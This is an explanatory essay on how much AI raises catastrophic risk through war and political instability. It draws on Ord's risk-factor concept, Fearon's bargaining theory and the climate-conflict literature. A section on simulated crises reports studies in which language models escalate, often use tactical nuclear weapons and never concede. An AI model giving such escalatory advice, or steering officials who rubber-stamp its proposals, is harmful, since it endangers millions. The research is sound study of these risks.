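# Estimating how much AI raises catastrophic risk through conflict and instability

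## What does it mean to call AI a risk factor for catastrophe?

A risk factor for catastrophe is something that makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without being its immediate cause. War between the most powerful states is the usual example. The fighting itself might leave most of humanity alive, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or build something worse. Artificial intelligence (AI) may also be a risk factor. If AI makes wars and political breakdowns more frequent or more deadly, it adds to the chance of catastrophe even if no AI system ever attacks anyone.

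Most writing on AI and catastrophe concerns direct risk, where AI systems do the harm themselves or people use them as weapons. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of a malicious actor who uses an AI model's help to create and release a biological weapon. Indirect risk is harm that arises because AI changed the chance or the course of a conflict. Chin's example of such a second-order effect is automation that causes mass unemployment, which then leads to political instability and social breakdown. Some cases involve both kinds of risk. If AI helps to start a war and AI-guided drones then do much of the killing, an estimator has to assign those deaths to one category to avoid counting them twice.

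### Catastrophe, conflict and instability

Catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. With a world population above eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War would not qualify, since it killed about 75 million people, roughly 3% of humanity at the time.

Authors define catastrophe very differently, so a probability estimated under one definition does not carry over to another. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as catastrophic, a standard that both world wars meet. Philosophers more often write about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which depends on whether the loss is permanent and not on the number of dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reflects this distinction by sorting outcomes into recoverable disruption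 or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment of humanity, and extinction. A war that killed a billion people would meet the 10% threshold but might still be recoverable, while a permanent world dictatorship could be existential even if it killed comparatively few.

Conflict means armed fighting between states or within one. Its most dangerous form is great power war, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice Revisited* as war "between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs". Most of those countries now have nuclear weapons. Instability is the breakdown of political order short of war, through coups, mass unrest, or the collapse of democratic government. A coup on its own kills few people compared with a catastrophe, but it can lead to war, change who commands a nuclear arsenal, or leave a government unable to deal with another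 emergency.

### Ord's definition

Ord gave the idea of an existential risk factor its usual form in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. He modelled it on global health, where researchers divide ill health among immediate causes, such as cancer and heart disease, but also work out how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Existential risk can be analysed in the same two ways. Researchers can divide the total among asteroids, pandemics, AI and other sources, or they can estimate how much the total would change if a condition that contributes to several of these risks increased or decreased.

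In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from the time of the book's release, Ord imagines a button that guarantees a century without great power war. The contribution of great power war is the total risk in the world as it is, minus the total risk once somebody has pressed the button. Write $X$ for an existential catastrophe, $F$ for the level of the factor, and $P(X \mid F)$ for the probability of $X$ given that level. Then:

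$\text{contribution of } F = P(X \mid F \text{ at its present level}) - P(X \mid F \text{ at its lowest level})$

If the result is positive, $F$ is a risk factor. Ord calls something a security factor if more of it lowers the total risk, and he suggests education as a possible example. Because the comparison is between levels, one variable can be both, raising the risk over part of its range and lowering it over another part. Ord allows for such variables, and AI could well be one.

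Ord puts total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six. He treats great power war as a risk factor, and thinks that removing it would reduce the total by something like a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the risk he assigns to asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly. He guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, compared with about 0.1 as a direct threat. These are personal judgements, and he calls the climate range "very rough kind of guesses".

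Ord also thinks the concept of a risk factor is dangerous. Almost any social problem affects existential risk to some degree, so people can use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. The definition sets no minimum size, so something that adds a millionth of a percentage point to the risk still qualifies. It is therefore more useful to ask how much AI raises the risk than whether it is a risk factor.

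### Measuring the size

Let $p_1$ be the probability of catastrophe with the factor present and $p_0$ the baseline risk, the probability in a comparable world without it. Epidemiologists have standard ways to compare the two:

| Measure | Formula | If the risk goes from 2% to 2.88% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | $p_1 / p_0$ | 1.44 |
| Added risk | $p_1 - p_0$ | 0.88 percentage points |
| Attributable fraction | $(p_1 - p_0) / p_1$ | 31% |

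The attributable fraction is the share of the risk that would vanish without the factor. It equals one minus the inverse of the risk ratio, so neither measure indicates how large the risk is. If a factor raises a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 2.88 in 10,000, the risk ratio is still 1.44 and the attributable fraction is still 31%, but the added risk is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Ord similarly observes that the importance of a stressor like climate change depends on the size of the other risks it multiplies. His estimate for great power war corresponds to an attributable fraction of 10%, an added risk of 1.7 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 1.11.

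The same estimate can be accurately presented as "AI raises the risk by 44%" or as "AI adds less than one percentage point."

### Frequency and severity

A catastrophe through conflict requires that a conflict breaks out and that it then becomes a catastrophe, so its probability is a product:

$P(\text{catastrophe through conflict}) = P(\text{conflict}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{conflict})$

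Call $P(\text{conflict})$ the frequency and $P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{conflict})$ the severity. AI could change either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI the chance of a great power war over some period is 20%, and that such a war has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The baseline risk is 2%. Now let AI raise the frequency to 24% and the severity to 12%. The risk becomes 0.24 × 0.12, or 2.88%. The added 0.88 points break up as follows:

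- 0.4 points come from frequency: 4 more points of war, at the old severity of 10%.
- 0.4 points come from severity: the old 20% chance of war, with 2 more points of severity.
- 0.08 points come from both together: the extra wars are also deadlier than they would have been.

Frequency and severity each rise by 20%, but the risk rises by 44% because the ratios multiply (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The joint term adds little here, but it grows quickly as the effects get larger. If AI doubled both frequency and severity, the risk would go from 2% to 8%, and the joint term would account for 2 of the 6 added percentage points.

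It also explains why shares of blame can sum to more than 100%. Without AI's effect on frequency, the risk would be 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%, eliminating 0.48 of the 0.88 percentage points that AI added, or 55%. Without its effect on severity, the risk would be 0.24 × 0.10, which is also 2.4%, so that share is 55% too. The two shares sum to 109% because both include the same 0.08 points. In the doubling example, the shares sum to 133%.

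AI's share of the risk can also overlap with the shares of other risk factors. If a catastrophe requires both an AI-driven crisis and a large nuclear arsenal, removing either one prevents it, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the shares of different risk factors "don't have to add to one" because, after one factor is eliminated, eliminating another achieves less than its share would suggest. An attributable fraction of 31% for AI therefore doesn't mean that the fractions for all other factors add up to 69%.

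In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe by causing a cluster of harms, including disinformation, the spread of dangerous weapons and unemployment, that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation. Bales warns that anyone dividing the damage among the harms must be careful not to double count. The paper argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, so it doesn't help estimate how large the joint effect might be.

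The product leaves out some of the risk that Ord's definition includes. His button removes the threat of war as well as war itself, and he expects part of the gain to come from governments cooperating more and building fewer weapons. For example, the product excludes a disaster in which rival states race to build advanced AI, skimp on safety, and lose control of it without going to war.

Severity is also an average over the conflicts that occur, so it can fall even when no war becomes safer. If the 4 extra points of conflict in the example were all minor clashes, each with a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, average severity would fall from 10% to 8.5%, but the total risk would rise slightly, to 2.04%.

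### Compared with what?

Every one of these measures needs $p_0$, the risk in a world that doesn't exist. Somebody has to describe that world, which researchers call the counterfactual, and the answer depends heavily on the description. Keep the risk with AI at 2.88% and try some baselines, all of them invented:

| Counterfactual | Baseline risk | Added risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
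| No AI | 2.0% | 0.88 points | 31% |
| AI without military use | 2.3% | 0.58 points | 20% |
| Slower AI | 2.6% | 0.28 points | 10% |

Three analysts could agree on every fact about the actual world and still report these three results. The comparison with a world without AI suits a question about blame, but no government can choose that world. A legislature debating limits on the pace of development needs the comparison with slower AI development. Negotiators of an arms-control treaty need the comparison with a world where armies do not use AI, which still has AI-driven unemployment and disinformation. Even the sign of the estimate can change, because slower development would lower the risk if governments used the time to adapt, but might raise it if it only prolonged a tense race.

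Estimates of AI's contribution to risk also depend on what else is assumed to change when AI is absent. When Ord imagines a century without climate change, he includes indirect effects, such as campaigners turning to other problems and international tension falling. A narrower counterfactual would remove only the warming and hold everything else fixed. The choice could make a large difference for AI. The United States and China were rivals before they competed over AI, and without it they might compete just as hard over something else. In that case, AI accounts for little of the tension between them. An analyst who removes the AI race and assumes nothing would replace it will attribute all of the race's tension to AI.

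An estimate of risk can also change when the risk itself has not. Ord gives two separate reasons for his lower estimate of climate risk. Emissions are on a lower path than the worst projections, partly because people acted, and that reduced the risk itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less probable, but the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed. Likewise, a historian who showed that great power wars are more common than people had assumed would raise both $p_1$ and $p_0$, but we would still need evidence that AI contributes to the risk of war.

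### Early accounts of AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied Ord's concept to AI systems that already existed or that developers could soon build. Its causal graph has arrows from AI to the things it disturbs: states' relations with each other, with corporations and with their own citizens, as well as cybersecurity and social media. More arrows run from these to sources of existential risk such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and unaligned artificial general intelligence (a system with at least human-level ability whose goals conflict with human values).

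The colour of each arrow shows the mechanism. On one path, AI increases tension between states, which leads to an arms race in which they neglect safety and divert attention from other dangers. On another, the tension leads to a great power war in which nuclear or biological weapons are used. Cybersecurity affects the risk only through relations between states, for instance by making attack easier than defence.

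Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively single out relations between states as the most important effect to study, because tension there acts on five of the six sources of risk in their graph. But this relies on the number of arrows, and one arrow into a large risk can matter more than five into small ones. They call such deductions "speculative at best" and leave numerical estimates to future work. They also deliberately set aside AI's benefits, so even with a number on every arrow, the graph would give only the harm AI does through these channels. The added risk is that harm minus the harm AI averts by preventing or containing conflict.

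*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths to existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh regards as the conventional view, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-driven disruptions build up over years and weaken institutions, markets and social trust. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, and civilisation does not recover.

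A war could be that final shock. The years of erosion would have raised the severity in the product above, and an investigator who looked only at how the war began would miss AI's part in the outcome. The accumulative hypothesis also involves critical thresholds. An additional disruption may barely affect a sturdy society but badly damage a fragile one, so no single risk ratio for AI would hold at all times. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the thresholds and leaves the probabilistic treatment of existential risk to other work.

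Researchers have spent more than fifteen years trying to estimate how much changes in climate increase armed conflict. The claim has the same form as the one about AI, in that a change in background conditions is thought to make fighting more frequent. These researchers have far more data than exists for AI and still disagree about what it shows, so their dispute is a good guide to how much to trust an estimate for AI.

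## How could AI make conflict more likely, or less?

Wars start because governments decide to fight, so AI can only make war more likely by changing those decisions or the errors that lead to them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would end in, and the paper tries to explain why they sometimes can't.

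### The bargaining account

Fearon's illustration has two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), and both prefer any split that leaves them with more than that. In general, suppose state A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$, as fractions of what is at stake. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share lies between

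$p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$

This is the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve and can't correct the error by talking. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If each is certain of victory and values war at $80 after its costs, no split satisfies both. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan could win would have revealed its plan of attack.

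The other reason is a commitment problem. Both states know of a deal they prefer to war, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but thinks states can usually find a compromise by offering money or concessions on other issues. His analysis leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from wars while their citizens suffer the harm, although he considers both important.

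AI could narrow the bargaining range by making war cheaper. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security figures, who warned that AI could lower the political cost of war and normalise "riskless warfare". Suppose machines replaced soldiers and war cost each state $5 instead of $20. The range would shrink from $30–$70 to $45–$55. A deal would still exist, but if both sides overestimated their chances of winning by more than 5 percentage points, no split would satisfy them both. With war at $20, their errors would have to exceed 20 points.

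### A rival about to pull ahead

Suppose state A is about to become much stronger than state B. A can promise not to exploit its new strength, but B knows that A will want better terms once it is stronger. B may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

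In his model, the thing in dispute yields a benefit in every period, which we can take to be a year. A's chance of winning a war is $q_1$ this year and $q_2$ from next year on, and $\delta$ is the weight that both states give to next year relative to this one. B attacks now if

$\delta q_2 - q_1 > c_B (1 - \delta)^2$

Suppose each year counts 90% as much as the one before, and fighting a war would hurt B as much as losing everything in dispute for one year. If A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 55% next year, B accepts the change. If it will rise to 60%, B attacks now, even if A offers it everything in dispute until then. A slower rise would give A more years to make concessions that keep B from attacking.

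AI would make this problem worse if it caused large, sudden shifts in power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and claims that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

For that to happen, B's leaders must foresee the shift, expect it to be large, and think an attack would prevent it. Experts disagree even about who will have advanced AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 foreign policy experts from April to June 2026. They found that 46% expected the most advanced AI to still be concentrated in a few hands in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. A lead in AI also isn't yet a military lead. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told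 Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. A government that can't tell whether its rival's AI will change the military balance has a weaker reason to start a war over it, unless it assumes the worst.

Attacking a rival would be more tempting if a small attack could be enough. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that an aggressor might do substantial damage by hitting data centres alone. But the rival could keep copies of its models elsewhere, and it might retaliate against much more than data centres.

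If AI makes conflict more likely in this way, we should see governments name a date by which a rival's AI will become intolerable, plan around that date, and threaten or sabotage data centres and chip factories. Export controls on chips are weaker evidence, because a government might want them for commercial reasons or just to stay ahead.

Better intelligence about each other's strength would do little to help, because in Fearon's model the two states agree completely about who is stronger and who soon will be, and they fight anyway. The rising state could help by giving up some of its advantage. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. A state that leads in AI could similarly share access to its systems or accept limits that others can check. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could help states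 specify commitments precisely, for example in a disarmament agreement that binds each party only if the others join.

History also suggests that fear of a rising rival is usually one of several causes of war. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, which made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### Finding hidden missiles

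A state that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would have little reason to fear retaliation. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI might make these easier to find by picking out faint signals in large amounts of sonar and satellite data or by speeding up the development of better sensors.

Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last submarine first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They offer no evidence that research will speed up that much.

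In Fearon's terms, the danger is a first-strike advantage. In the earlier $100 example, war costs each side $20. If whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time, each state needs at least $40 to accept peace, so a deal is still possible. If the attacker wins 80% of the time, each needs $60, and no division of $100 gives both enough. Both would prefer many possible deals to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack first.

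Nuclear war costs far more than $20 out of $100, so the advantage would have to be nearly total, which makes this route to conflict look weak. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only 35%. Even at 99% per submarine, at least one survives about one time in ten, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker also has to sink them at almost the same moment and deal with any missiles on land.

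Deterrence can become less stable even if no one has a reliable first strike. A government that merely suspects its submarines are visible may put missiles on higher alert, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Each of these changes makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. Along with larger arsenals and submarines that stay close to home, they would be signs that deterrence is becoming less stable. A successful test of a new sensor would show only that the first step, detecting submarines, is possible.

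Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war. Some offensive technology could even make war less attractive to cautious states, by making both total victory and total defeat more likely.

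AI can also help the side that is hiding. It could plan quieter routes, control decoys, or detect the sensors that are searching for a submarine. Tracking also has a peaceful use, because states can count each other's mobile launchers to check whether a rival is keeping to an arms-control treaty.

### Faster decisions and false alarms

Wars can also start by mistake. Clarke and Whittlestone describe automated border systems that fire at each other by accident, and prediction systems that wrongly warn of an imminent attack. They add that automation could make decisions faster and more complex even if humans still make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns of shorter response times and failures that are harder to address. Brandt and Segal report that the experts they surveyed think military AI makes great power conflict more likely, but give no percentage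 or probability, so the survey doesn't show how large the danger is.

Faster analysis by itself gives leaders more time to decide. A government whose analysts assess a warning in two minutes instead of ten has eight extra minutes to think. It loses time only if its rival's forces also move faster, or if it commits itself to responding sooner.

A false alarm causes a mistaken response only if the people who receive it act on it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). How much this protects against false alarms depends on how willing those people are to doubt the warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces ten false alarms per decade and officers act on 1% of them. If AI halves the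 number of false alarms, but officers come to trust the system more and act on 3%, the expected number of mistaken responses rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per decade.

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists names it among the main risks if AI proves to be a powerful but manageable technology. Training might help officers resist it, but habits of obedience might make them more prone to it than other people.

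Evidence on how professionals behave is limited. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically detectable effect on what the teams recommended. The experts may have paid too little attention to the weapon's reliability, or they may have been equally cautious about all AI weapons. Forty-eight teams are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

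Evidence that AI is making conflict more likely would include shorter gaps between warning and response in exercises, new rules that let machines act without approval, and incidents in which officers acted on a false warning from an AI system. Militaries keep many such records secret, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that there are none. AI could also reduce the danger by detecting real launches earlier and checking one sensor against another. The net effect depends on how many false alarms there are and how people respond to them, and a drop in false alarms is much easier to measure than an improvement in people's responses.

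### False information in a crisis

Leaders in a crisis already distrust what their rivals tell them. In July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning changed few minds in Berlin.

AI makes it easy to fabricate recordings, images and documents. A forgery might persuade a government that an attack has taken place, or make the public too angry for its leaders to compromise. Even if no forgery fools anyone, leaders who know that any recording could be fake may dismiss a genuine offer to back down. Clarke and Whittlestone add that AI could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack, which makes launching one less risky for the attacker. Some of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that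 governments would manipulate information to drive their own populations to war.

Even a convincing forgery can't easily change a government's decision, because governments can check it using satellites, spies and direct lines to each other, and it has to influence them before someone exposes it. Leaders already discount each other's statements, so a faked statement may have little effect. Forgeries seem more likely to matter where a government has poor intelligence of its own, or where a crowd can force it to act within hours.

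The number of fakes that circulate during a war is poor evidence of whether AI makes conflict more likely. A better test is whether a forgery led leaders to mobilise troops, launch a strike or break off talks when they would not otherwise have done so. Archives and inquiries might establish this, but probably only years later.

AI could also make conflict much less likely by giving leaders better information. In 1904, for example, Russia might have been more willing to compromise if it had understood Japan's army better. Pruet and colleagues write that AI systems have become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Clarke and Whittlestone expect machine translation to help states find common ground, and suggest that AI could be used to create incentives to share information truthfully.

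But Japan's far better intelligence service had found the weak points in Russia's position and helped its army plan an effective offensive in the same war. AI should reduce misjudgement if it improves both sides' intelligence, but if it improves only one side's, it may help that side attack. Leaders also have to use what they learn, and Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its chances of winning because its opponent stood firm in a crisis.

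### Job loss and concentrated power

AI could also lead to conflict by changing politics within states. If it quickly put many people out of work, it might cause mass unrest or increase support for leaders who promise to overturn the political order. If it let a small group run the police, the army and the administration with few human helpers, that group could hold power against the wishes of almost everyone else.

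A ruler who needs neither soldiers nor voters could make war more likely, because such a ruler suffers little from it. This is one of the causes of war that Fearon set aside. A collapsing government could also make war more likely, because it may lose control of its weapons and its civil war may draw in great powers.

Brandt and Segal found that only 5% of the experts they surveyed thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. The experts' main concerns included job losses, democratic backsliding, and powerful AI firms' influence over their regulators. These are mostly North American views, since 84% of the experts who gave their location were there. Brandt and Segal asked about worries and did not trace how job losses would lead to war.

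This is the longest of the five routes, and each added step lowers its probability. If mass job loss, unrest, political breakdown and war each had a 30% chance given the step before, the whole chain would have a 0.8% chance. These figures are again invented, and a government could collapse without mass unemployment, but a series of plausible steps can still be very unlikely as a whole. The least likely step is probably from unrest to breakdown, because many governments survive long periods of protest and high unemployment.

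If AI causes unrest, the unrest should appear first where AI has displaced the most workers, and it should be greater there than in similar places that were less affected. Researchers would have to separate AI's effect from those of inflation, elections and other causes of unrest. They face the same difficulty when they study whether a drought caused a civil war.

AI could make societies more stable too. Clarke and Whittlestone think it could speed up economic growth, which has accompanied falling poverty in developing countries, but they are unsure whether it will increase or reduce inequality overall. AI surveillance may also help governments prevent protests and coups, which would reduce measured instability but make it harder for citizens to remove a dangerous ruler.

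### Language models in simulated crises

There is little direct evidence on these routes, but researchers have tested how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave when they play the role of a government or advise one. These tests are mainly relevant to the danger that leaders will rely on automated advice.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight fictional nations, with the same language model controlling all eight in each run. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear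 weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

No humans played, so the experiment could not show whether the models were more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by having experts advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, then having three OpenAI models simulate teams of players in the same game. In the second half of the game, an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9.

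The models were not more aggressive than the humans in every respect. In the first half, they were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them also used the AI weapon more to select targets. The models were poor at imitating particular people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

More recent models have played longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

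At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. This is how often each model reached each level in the games it played:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

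No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules explain at least part of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, players were told that an opportunity would not come again. The game also included accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, each time after it had chosen a very severe nuclear action but not the most severe one.

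Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use with a different design. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising and the description of the danger. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of responses, depending on the model.

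The answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer on all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10% of the time when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

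The language of a prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a strike in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Touchent then repeated this version with the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a strike in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language.

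GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its results depended heavily on the design. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Payne's games averaged about 16 turns and gave a model many chances to escalate. The incentives also differed. In Touchent's game, a launch always won and the opponent could never retaliate, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no score to maximise. An estimator therefore can't take a single "rate of nuclear use" for GPT-5.2 from these studies and put it into a risk calculation.

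### What a simulated crisis can show

Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful than the overall rates. If a researcher changes only the language or the country and the model's advice changes too, a defence ministry has good reason not to rely on a single answer from that model. Researchers can also find failures that nobody expected, such as the complete absence of concessions in Payne's games. Simulations are also useful because researchers can easily repeat them, and real nuclear crises are rare.

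These simulations are much weaker evidence about what governments will do. A real leader considering a nuclear strike faces the possible death of millions, including people they know, whereas a model in a game faces a lower score. Leaders can also delay, consult allies or ask for more information, and many simulations don't offer those options. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, and the models did so in 12 of 64 responses on escalation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests models in games based on theories of war, explicitly does not claim that the models behave like human leaders or states.

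The effect on the risk of war also depends on how governments use AI. An aggressive model adds nothing to the risk if officials ignore its advice or never consult it. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could become so overloaded that they approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. Payne notes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects them to have more influence on matters such as selecting targets and assessing escalation.

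Even a model that officials always obeyed would raise the risk only if it gave more dangerous advice than the people it replaced. A model that recommends nuclear threats in 20% of crises is an improvement if human advisers would recommend them in 30%, but a serious problem if they would in only 5%. Of these experiments, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues included human players, and it tested models that are now several generations old. The human record on nuclear use is also limited. Payne points out that people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and that no great power crisis in that time ended in their use, which could reflect a strong taboo or good luck.

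A better experiment would put teams of officials through the same crisis, give a randomly chosen half of them advice from a current model, and compare how far the two groups escalate. This would measure the combined effect of the model's advice and the officials' trust in it, which none of these experiments did.

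## Why do studies of the same climate and conflict data disagree?

Nobody can run an experiment on real wars, so researchers who study climate and conflict rely on historical records. In one of their main disputes, over temperature and civil war in Africa, the two sides used much the same data but reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they chose different variables, units, time lags, controls and forms of the equation. A full set of such choices is called a specification.

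### The original dispute

Burke, Satyanath and colleagues (2009), in *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa*, compared hotter and cooler years in about forty sub-Saharan countries from 1981 to 2002. They counted a country as at war in any year when a civil war killed at least 1,000 people in battle, which was the case in 98 of 889 country-years (11%). Their model gave each country its own average level of war and its own trend over time, then estimated whether war was more common in years warmer than the country's temperature trend.

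When a year was 1°C hotter, the chance of war was 4.5 percentage points higher that year and 0.9 points higher the next. The average chance was 11%, so the first increase was about 40% in relative terms. Combined with climate projections, this result implied 54% more armed conflict by 2030, and 393,000 additional battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones.

The original estimate was imprecise. When the model also includes rainfall, the same-year effect is 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of about 0 to 8.6 points.

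Halvard Buhaug, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replied in *Climate not to blame for African civil wars* (2010). Hsiang (2014), in *Knowing what we know*, a lecture on how to compare studies, sets the two papers' results side by side. Buhaug reproduced the original finding and then changed the specification in three steps:

- He removed the country averages, then the trends, then both. The effect held up only when the model included the two together.
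- He restored both and tried five other definitions of civil war. None gave a significant effect of temperature.
- He changed most of the model at once. He studied only the outbreak of wars, measured temperature as a departure from the previous year or from the country's normal level, dropped the country averages and trends, and added controls for income, recent conflict, the end of the Cold War and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power. Temperature still had no detectable effect, but poverty and exclusion did.

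Burke's team defended the finding in a letter, *Climate robustly linked to African civil war* (Burke, Miguel and colleagues, 2010), and at greater length in *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010).

### Which years count as war?

Suppose a civil war kills 300 people in 1990, 2,000 in 1991, 1,500 in 1992 and 400 in 1993. The definitions in this dispute date it differently:

| Definition | Years counted |
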